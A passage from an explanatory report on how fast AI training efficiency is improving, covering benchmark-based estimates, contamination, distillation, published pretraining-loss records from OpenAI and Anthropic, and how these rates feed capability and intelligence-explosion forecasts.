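Three higher levels had only two models each and gave estimates of 2× to 11× a year. The median of all twelve is 16×. Scher prefers an average that excludes the top three levels and gives the rest similar weights. That average is 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×.

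The weighted average of 57× depends heavily on one row, the score of 45. Without that row, the average falls to about 25×, while the median stays at 16×. The row begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, according to Epoch AI's estimates, but training methods did not improve that much in a week. The Rosetta Stone paper gives a similar warning about GPT-5, which matched Grok 4 a month later with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that would be a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million×.

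GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20. Weaker models had probably passed some of those levels earlier with less compute, but they lack a score or a compute estimate, so the lines for the lowest rows start too high.

Errors in the compute estimates also inflate the rate, because the method selects the models with the lowest estimated compute. A few wrong database entries led an early version of the analysis to give a rate of about 200× a year. Scher corrected them and found that using only the compute estimates Epoch AI rates as confident gave a median of 13× and a weighted average of 47×.

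As another check, Scher compared two Alibaba models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with about an eleventh of the training compute, which implies an efficiency gain of at least 47× a year. However, the newer model reasons before it answers, and it wrote about seven times as much text on the ten tests. The versions without post-training were close in ability, which suggests that much of the saving came before the reasoning training.

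One reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the results. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16× and a weighted average of 44×. The reader withdrew that claim but still thought a method was unreliable if small choices could change its result so much. Some rows do change greatly when a single model is left out. For a score of 40, the annual fall ranges from 9× to about 17,000×, depending on which model is omitted.

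Their forecasts were nevertheless close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached a score of about 65 in September 2025 with 3.8e24 FLOP. Scher predicted that 1.9e23 FLOP would be enough to reach that score a year later, a 20-fold fall, and the reader predicted 3e23, a 13-fold fall. The reader expected even the 13-fold figure to overstate true progress, since later models get more benchmark-specific training. A median of around 16× fairly describes how scores and recorded compute changed in these data, but a rate of 60× has much weaker support.

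### Catch-up and the frontier

Catch-up progress affects how soon smaller companies, or people with harmful aims, can build a model as capable as today's best. Forecasts of the best models depend instead on how much further a leading company can get with a given amount of compute because its training recipe has improved. Nobody can observe this directly, because it would require training a model with an old recipe and a modern amount of compute.

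Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the goal is achievable, may learn how the leader reached it, and can train on the leader's outputs. But if extra compute improves frontier models only a little, a better training recipe at the frontier could be worth a very large amount of compute.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined both ends of the range. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models. Their regression splits each score, expressed as log-odds, into four parts:

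ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here p is the score after correcting for guessing. The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder is specific to each model.

Models in the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models in the first, for the same compute and developer. A tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79, so the efficiency gain is 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5×. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, which makes the gain roughly 3.5× a year. This estimate is fragile, since all of the gain appears between the first and second periods and none between the second and third. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, the same calculation gives only 2.2×, and the data are consistent with zero progress.

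Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with GPT-4.5, the best in their last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Growth in compute alone predicts an increase of 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3. GPT-4.5 scored 1.3 lower than its compute and developer would suggest. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to scale.

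OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so this comparison relies on an estimate of 4e27 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the same regression would predict a rise of 2.1 instead of 2.9, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear. Excluding every model with a compute figure from that website didn't change the main conclusion, but it also removed the largest company models.

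The savings look much larger at low scores. Mertens and colleagues tracked the least training compute any model needed to score 15%. Among major developers, it fell 50-fold from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Estimates of the efficiency gain from the same dataset can therefore be modest or huge, depending on whether the researcher averages over models or picks those that used the least compute.

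### Contamination and training on the test task

Searches have found benchmark questions in web corpora, and the training data of newer models may include more of them. It may also include more questions that are merely similar, which is harder to detect and, for most purposes, legitimate.

By around November 2023, developers had begun to report adding instructions and questions to pretraining data, or choosing the data by its effect on benchmark scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured the effect of these practices by comparing models released before and after that month. The study tested 56 models without post-training, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

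The researchers then trained every model on the same task-specific data before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Three passes through this data took very little compute compared with pretraining. The older models improved greatly, the newer ones much less, and the gap between them disappeared. On a plot of the best score at each level of compute, the area that newer models had added shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

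Researchers tested this explanation by giving the practice to only some of the older models. Those models gained a lead similar to that of the newer models, but it disappeared once every model had received the same practice.

The newer models probably hadn't memorized the test questions. In the cloze format, where the model never sees the answer choices, they had no significant lead on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models had a large lead. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to cloze removed their lead. Memorizing test questions should help in both formats, so the newer models had mainly become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

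This is strong evidence against treating a lead on MMLU as a general efficiency gain, but it doesn't show that training recipes didn't improve. After the adjustment, Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar pretraining compute, even though its balance of parameters and tokens was much further from optimal. Something else about its recipe must have compensated.

The adjustment may also remove some real progress. If better data teach a model skills that it could also learn with a little fine-tuning, the gain still helps people who use the model as it is, though it matters little to a developer who plans to fine-tune anyway.

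The Rosetta Stone researchers looked for the same problem by comparing scores on benchmarks from 2024 onwards that leading AI companies had reported in their own publications with scores on those they hadn't. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to about twice the compute at the average k. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced one as large. This test would miss any training that raised scores on both kinds of benchmark, such as practice with a common question format, so the result doesn't contradict Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues.

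### Distillation and synthetic data

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an earlier language model, with about 3% of its training compute. This is a gain of more than 30× if only DistilBERT's training counts, but training both models took slightly more compute than training BERT alone.

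Minitron 4B, the model behind the 50-fold reduction in compute on MMLU-Pro, is a similar case. Nvidia cut it down from a 15-billion-parameter model and retrained it to imitate the original on about 94 billion tokens. The dataset's figure of roughly 2.5e21 FLOP covers only that retraining. Training the original model on 8 trillion tokens took about 7e23 FLOP, several times the compute used to train Flan-UL2, the older model in the comparison.

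Synthetic data, which one model generates to train others, has the same effect on compute accounting. Microsoft's Phi models rely heavily on it. In the regression by Mertens and colleagues, Microsoft appears to use compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers. But the compute used to generate the synthetic text isn't counted, and the text may also resemble benchmark questions. How much each of these two factors contributes to Microsoft's apparent advantage is unknown.

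Whether to count the teacher's compute depends on whether the estimate is for catch-up progress or progress at the frontier. Scher argues that excluding distilled models makes no sense for catch-up progress, because followers can use existing models. At the frontier, there may be no stronger teacher, and distillation can then reduce the compute needed to reach a capability level without helping anyone exceed it.

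The Rosetta Stone paper leaves known distilled models out of its main estimate, and including them lowers it only from 6× to 5× a year. This is weak evidence that distillation has little effect, because companies often don't disclose it and some models in the main estimate may also be distilled.

### Post-training and reasoning

Benchmark scores reflect everything a developer did to a model, but most compute estimates cover only pretraining. This mattered less when post-training used little compute. Epoch AI estimates that most language models used to receive about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, companies found ways to train reasoning models that made much larger amounts of post-training worthwhile. Epoch AI estimates that this cut the pretraining compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold.

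A one-time gain of 10× has a large effect on the annual rate over a short period. Spread over two years, it multiplies the rate by about 3.2, raising 5× a year to 16×. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, which offsets part of the compute saved in training.

Reasoning can't explain all of the catch-up Scher measured. For scores of 35 and 40, the lines begin in January 2025, when reasoning models already existed, and the compute requirement still fell by 16× to 26× a year. But those rates come from less than eight months of data, and companies were still improving their reasoning training during that time.

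Reasoning models also make recent estimates hard to compare with older ones. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which uses the Rosetta Stone method, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Ho and colleagues' regression stops in 2023 and excludes post-training. A higher rate for 2023 to 2025 could mean that pretraining recipes improved faster, but it could equally mean that the measurement now includes a new stage of training.

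### Ho's survey of the estimates

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led the Rosetta Stone study, compared the available estimates. The central estimates for pretraining, some of which include part of the gains from post-training, range from about 3× to 20× a year, with error bars spanning 1.1× to 300×. The estimates for post-training are even rougher. Anthropic estimates 3× a year, but describes the figure as informal and gives no reasoning for it.

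Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. Ho says this guess might change from day to day. The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b also supports a rate of at least several-fold, but like most of the other recent estimates, it has problems such as benchmark-specific training and unrecorded compute.

Ho also notes that a gain of 10× a year seems odd when extended over several years. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, which at that rate implies a million-fold gain, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain it. Ho thinks better data and gains that grow with compute probably account for much of it, but isn't sure they explain all of it.

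### Similar rates for different things

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes gives different causes for three similar rates of about 3× to 4× a year. He attributes one of them, Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time, mostly to the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales.

Another estimate is a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He describes companies finding many small improvements of around 1.2×, some of 2× and an occasional one of 10×. Byrnes calculates that this rate implies a gain of at least 3,000× over seven years of work on Transformers, even allowing for slower early progress, and finds that implausible.

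Byrnes suspects that some improvements are counted twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut utilization from 60% to 40% of peak speed. Its engineers then get utilization back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5× improvement in its methods, but anyone measuring the growth in compute would already have counted the new chips at full efficiency.

The third rate concerns the cost of running models. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and other MIT researchers found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had fallen 5× to 10× a year. After limiting the comparison to open models and adjusting for falling hardware prices, they attributed about 3× a year to better algorithms. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of this. As the largest models improve, so do the small models distilled from them, which soon pass scores that once required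 a large model. The price of an answer can therefore fall quickly even if training the best models gets no cheaper.

Byrnes estimates that new architectures, optimizers and similar changes have improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the better split between parameters and tokens. Improvements in data and in methods for handling long texts add to that. As a rough check, Byrnes divides the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from faster use of the chips and 8× from data. This breakdown is guesswork, but multiplying the factors for algorithms and data gives 40× over seven years, or 1.7× a year, close to the rates Whitfill and Gundlach calculated in FLOP for the same task.

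## Pretraining loss records published by AI companies

AI companies can separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training because they measure each model's loss before post-training begins. Until late 2026, they almost never published these measurements. OpenAI released its record on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4. Both companies plotted loss against time rather than training compute, so their charts show how much their pretrained models have improved but not how much of the improvement came from greater efficiency.

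### OpenAI's 13 models

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mostly make use of it. The post gives the losses, also called log-perplexities, of 13 base models (models after pretraining but before post-training), starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all the losses on the same held-out text from its own codebase.

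overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Progress between these points was uneven. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the first fall of 0.08 took little more than a year at most. After that, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, there was little change until GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, which Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes as evidence for the claim in the title.

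In METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how it fits the trend.

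The slow rate of 0.022 a year covers both the early drop to GPT-4 and the flat years that followed. The early drop alone was roughly 0.07 a year or more, nearly half the recent rate, so the contrast with 2026 is greatest for the years after GPT-4.

The faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is still surprising, because scaling curves flatten as loss approaches its floor. If effective compute had grown at a steady rate, the loss would have fallen more slowly than before. Unless the measurement changed, effective compute must have grown much faster.

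### What a private test set leaves open

OpenAI tests its models on its own code to avoid contamination and memorization, according to Weights & Biases, a machine-learning software company. Using the same text every time also prevents changes in the test from producing a trend. Loss doesn't depend on whether a model has learned a multiple-choice format, and it doesn't bunch up near 100% as benchmark scores do.

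A change of tokenizer could still distort the record. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, while GPT-4o used the newer o200k. *Don't Worry About the Vase* mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the switch. If the new tokenizer's tokens were 2% longer on the code being tested, an equally good model would have a loss about 2% higher per token, or 0.018 at GPT-4's level. That equals nearly ten months of progress at the slow rate. An uncorrected switch could make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in loss afterwards.

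OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement. Ord also objects that training for recent models has focused more on code, which would lower their loss on a codebase more than on other text.

The best evidence on the second objection comes from open models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the base-model loss of 19 reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses were strongly correlated, and using one instead of another made little difference to the main result. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it, because OpenAI's record uses only one codebase. Each of Ivanov's sets combined three datasets, and losses on single datasets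 didn't always agree as well.

### Two compute histories for the same losses

A company can lower its loss by training with more compute, using a better recipe, or both. Separating these causes in the record requires knowing each model's training compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers loss by 0.07, and that a company releases three models at six-month intervals. The table gives two histories that produce the same losses.

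| Model | Loss | Compute, history A | Efficiency gain, A | Compute, history B | Efficiency gain, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 1e26 | 1× | 1e26 | 1× |
| Second | 0.83 | 5e26 | 2× | 2e26 | 5× |
| Third | 0.76 | 5e27 | 2× | 2e26 | 50× |

An outsider who sees only a company's pretraining losses can't tell how much of its progress came from larger training runs and how much from better efficiency. If effective compute rises 100-fold in a year, the company may have used 50 times as much compute and doubled its efficiency, or doubled its compute and improved its efficiency 50-fold.

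A record of unchanged losses is just as ambiguous. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out about 2.75 years apart. If OpenAI's training recipes had become 3× as efficient each year, the total gain would have been about 20×, and GPT-5.2 could have matched GPT-4's loss with a twentieth of the compute. OpenAI had a reason to train smaller models, since they are cheaper to run. But the losses would also match if neither the recipes nor the compute had changed.

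Even if the compute were known, converting a fall in loss into a multiplier would require a scaling curve for this particular test. The result depends heavily on the loss floor. In the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.15) under compute-optimal training, where C is compute. With that exponent, a fall from 0.90 to 0.76 corresponds to about 8.5× more effective compute if the floor is 0.4, but about 210× if the floor is 0.65. The exponent may not apply to OpenAI's code, and nobody knows the floor. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki names the unknown floor as a difficulty in the post.

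To estimate the efficiency gain, researchers would need each base model's training compute, parameter count and number of training tokens, as well as the losses of smaller models trained with the same recipe. They would also need to know whether a model was distilled from a larger one. The clearest evidence would come from training a model with the 2023 recipe at a 2026 compute budget.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* makes the comparison that OpenAI's record doesn't allow, between the company's own model and open base models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Nvidia. It uses loss on Magic's codebase and on private code acquired from others. Outsiders can usually estimate the compute behind open models from their published sizes and token counts. By Magic's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 2.5× as efficient as the earlier Kimi K2, and Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3× as efficient as K2. Magic found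 errors in some of the software that calculates open models' losses, and had another company, Fireworks, check the baselines. It also prepared the test text with a different document parser from the one it used for training, because a model can learn a parser's quirks. The gain of more than 10× is still Magic's claim about its own product.

The largest companies are unlikely to publish the missing details soon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, and details of an efficient training recipe could do that.

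### Delayed research and a delayed scale-up

If efficiency did improve unusually fast in 2026, one possible cause is that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki predicts a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, wrote that gains in compute efficiency appeared to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research and development.

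On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, in around March 2026, a model code-named Spud appeared, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's fit breaks at almost the same time. According to gw, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of human research, and then used computing power it already had for a series of larger runs. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, and gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, which leaves time for such a series if the runs overlapped.

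gw doesn't claim that this is certainly true, but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out. The numbers are at least plausible. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving by about 4× a year. Two years at that rate would give a 16× gain. In the invented example above, a 16× gain and about 6× more compute would together be enough to lower loss from 0.90 to 0.76.

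Amodei's figure deserves some weight because the head of an AI company can see training records that outsiders can't. But Amodei published no data with it, so readers can't check which models, tests or stages of training it covers. The figure is an informed guess and shouldn't count as a separate measurement alongside the experiments and regressions.

If gw is right, the efficiency gain in the 2026 models is real but took longer to accumulate than the dates suggest. Loss fell by 0.15 from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, which took roughly three and a half years, or about 0.04 a year. That average would be a better guide to the long-run pace than either of METR's two slopes. If loss kept falling by 0.156 a year for several more years, the decline would be hard to explain as a backlog.

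### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's record partially tests gw's explanation, because OpenAI's delays shouldn't affect another company's models. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, its chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), the curve runs from Claude 1 to Anthropic's latest internal models.

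The two companies' loss values aren't comparable, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units. A loss of 0.8 on one company's code could be harder to achieve than 0.7 on the other's. The steepness of the two curves also depends on the units, but a reader can compare the curves' shapes to see whether each company's loss began to fall faster than before.

METR added such a comparison to its November analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

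This partly supports gw. Anthropic, which had no long pause in its progress, shows a weaker break, as expected if much of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up. But problems specific to OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster. Both companies may have gained access to more computing power at about the same time, or research may have sped up at both. The charts don't show which, because both plot loss over time rather than against compute.

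### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But reinforcement learning has produced large gains in ability with almost no change in loss. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, lists the AECI scores that Kaplan gives for four OpenAI models. The AECI is Anthropic's variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

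| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. Epoch AI estimates that frontier models improve by 16.6 points a year, so if the two indices have the same scale, the gap equals about 16 months of progress. Lorica attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, but o1 and o3 both score higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost equal losses but different scores, at 130, 133 and 140.

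An estimate based on loss would correctly show almost no gain in pretraining efficiency between GPT-4o and o3, while one based on benchmarks would show a large gain.

Ivanov's results for open models give some idea of how much improvement loss doesn't capture. For models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and its base-model loss, corrected for tokenizer differences. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8–9.0), about half the best open models' gain of 13.3 points a year. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models.

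Kaplan has two other concerns, which apply mainly to using loss as a limit on development. A company can change its loss by adjusting the training mix or the format of the test, and a limit could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. As an extreme example of the first problem, Larsen and colleagues describe a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would do very badly on any measure of loss because ordinary text contains that letter. Companies have had little reason to manipulate their figures so far, but an agreed limit would give them one, so records published under it would be weaker evidence about efficiency.

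The opposite happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index showed a break in trend. Techkoll describes an explanation that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed on December 5. They suggest that a model's performance depends on both its base model and how well it uses additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning. The indices let models write as much as they need, so better use of output can raise scores even when loss barely changes. The researchers think the balance between these two sources of progress has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

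The timing fits this idea. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out that the pace of the Epoch index doubled in 2024 because of OpenAI's models, around the time reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat then. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same improvement in reasoning, arriving later. OpenAI could have improved mainly through reasoning in 2024 and 2025 and mainly through pretraining in 2026, with little change in the overall pace.

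METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a research note that has had less review than its full reports. One test would be to run OpenAI's models on the same benchmarks with a strict limit on output. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should follow the base models' loss more closely, improving slowly before 2026 and faster since.

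## How forecasts use the estimates

Forecasts of AI capability often start by multiplying the growth rate of training compute by that of algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows 4× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 12× a year. The forecaster extends that rate over several years and estimates what a model with that much effective compute could do.

Published efficiency rates run from barely above 1× to hundreds of times a year. Even a much narrower range gives very different totals after three years:

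| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year, if compute grows 4× | Three-year total | Three-year total with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 512× | 8× |
| 3× | 12× | 1,728× | 27× |
| 10× | 40× | 64,000× | 1,000× |

Changing the annual efficiency gain from 2× to 10× multiplies a three-year forecast of effective compute by 5³, or 125, whether or not physical compute grows. If physical compute grows 4× a year, it takes about three and a half years to increase by the same factor.

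Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* puts recent growth in effective compute at about 15× a year. It forecasts a roughly million-fold increase in the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company, equal to about five years of progress at the earlier pace. Its guess is that each tenfold increase allows three times as many copies of the AI, running 1.25× as fast, and improves ability by about 1.2 standard deviations among human professionals. This conversion is speculative and rests partly on exam results, where GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation above GPT-3.5 with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute.

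### Assumptions behind the multiplication

Multiplying the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency treats them as independent, as if efficiency would keep improving 3× a year even if companies stopped adding chips. That is doubtful, because researchers need compute to test ideas and some improvements help little until training runs are large.

The calculation also assumes that making a recipe ten times as efficient has the same effect as using ten times as much compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write capability as a function of A × T, where A is efficiency and T is training compute. If only the product matters, an experiment that varies compute alone also shows how much capability a better recipe would add. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if efficiency gains depend on scale. They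 cite Gundlach and colleagues as evidence for progress of 1.5× a year at small budgets and 2.5× at the frontier. Over three years, those rates compound to 3.4× and 16×, so a forecaster can't simply apply gains measured in small models to large ones.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) separates software improvements that make a model cheaper to run from those that let a company train a more capable model with the compute it has. Improvements of the first kind let a company run more copies of a model but, unlike extra training compute, don't make the copies more capable.

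Forecasts can also misjudge which developers benefit from efficiency gains. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) applies a single coefficient for progress in algorithms and data to every developer. This is a simplification, since a leading company may keep its best methods secret, and smaller developers would then improve more slowly.

If an efficiency gain grows with scale, a forecast that treats it as constant will be too low. For example, a hypothetical company that trains models with 1e26 FLOP finds a recipe that is 1.5× as efficient as its old one at that budget and 5× as efficient at 1e28. If its compute grows 4× a year, it reaches 1e28 after 3.3 years. Its effective compute, relative to the old recipe, is then 5e28 FLOP, but a forecaster who assumed a constant 1.5× gain would have predicted 1.5e28.

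If the gain follows a power law between those two budgets, it rises by about 1.44× a year without any further improvement to the recipe. If the company then stops adding compute, the gain will stay at 5×, but a forecaster who extends the 1.44× trend will expect it to grow another 3× over the next three years. If the company had kept its compute at 1e26 from the start, the gain would never have risen above 1.5×.

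### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made efficiency depend on compute growth. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

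Y is the time horizon, A is efficiency, C is training compute and E is the compute used for experiments. F can be any smooth function. The second equation is standard in the economics of innovation. A larger λ means extra experiments speed up progress more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new improvements rises faster with efficiency. If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

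Whitfill and colleagues also observe that the time horizon and total research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. They assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of that compute. It follows that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of the time horizon.

These are logarithmic rates, so halving compute growth of 4× a year gives 2× a year. In the standard calculation, efficiency would still improve 3× a year, and effective compute would grow 6× a year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency growth would also halve, to about 1.7× a year, and effective compute would grow 3.5× a year. After three years, effective compute would have grown 216× in the standard calculation and 42× in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

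OpenAI's projections of its compute spending imply slower growth from about 2028. When the forecasting model uses these projections, the predicted arrival of an AI model that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

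To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues checked whether time horizon rises as a power of training compute within two language-model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope fitted both families fairly well, explaining 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after a correction for how far each model was from compute-optimal training. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that two families are limited evidence, and the curve seems to flatten at the top. When the forecast includes this flattening, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

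The fitted slope is about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8×. If the horizon doubles every seven months, effective compute grows about 14× a year. Dividing by compute growth of about 4× a year gives an efficiency gain of about 3.4× a year. Whitfill and colleagues' own calculation gives 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of about 2× to 37×.

The model's least secure assumption is that experimental compute is the only input to research. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If staff numbers keep growing as OpenAI's have, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. But the recent trend fits the model less well. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites METR's updated figures, in which the horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023.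 Unless compute growth sped up by as much, the horizon's growth isn't proportional to compute growth, and a compute slowdown might cause a shorter delay than the forecast suggests.

### Software progress without more chips

Whitfill and colleagues' model also rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research so much that progress keeps accelerating without additional chips. Ho and Whitfill describe the dispute in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Some researchers expect very capable AIs to find algorithms for even more capable ones, compressing several years of progress into one. Others agree that progress would speed up but expect something to block the feedback loop.

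Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, framed the question in terms of the returns to software research, r. Researchers usually estimate it as

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 1, doubling the cumulative research effort doubles efficiency. Once AI does the research, greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of it. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

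Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5× a year while research staff grows about 2.4×. The ratio of their logarithms, r, is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. With the same growth in staff, efficiency growth of 2× a year would give an r of 0.8, and 10× would give 2.7.

Tadepalli's model adds a second condition, that AI must take over new research tasks quickly enough to keep the remaining human work from becoming a bottleneck. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges based on published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of cases. The share was 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the efficiency rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Tadepalli cautions that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The efficiency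 rate in this model refers mainly to the cost of running AI models, supplemented by pretraining estimates.

Cunningham and colleagues use training efficiency instead. They assume that efficiency and research inputs both grow 3× a year, so r is 1. In their model, progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9%, so they conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

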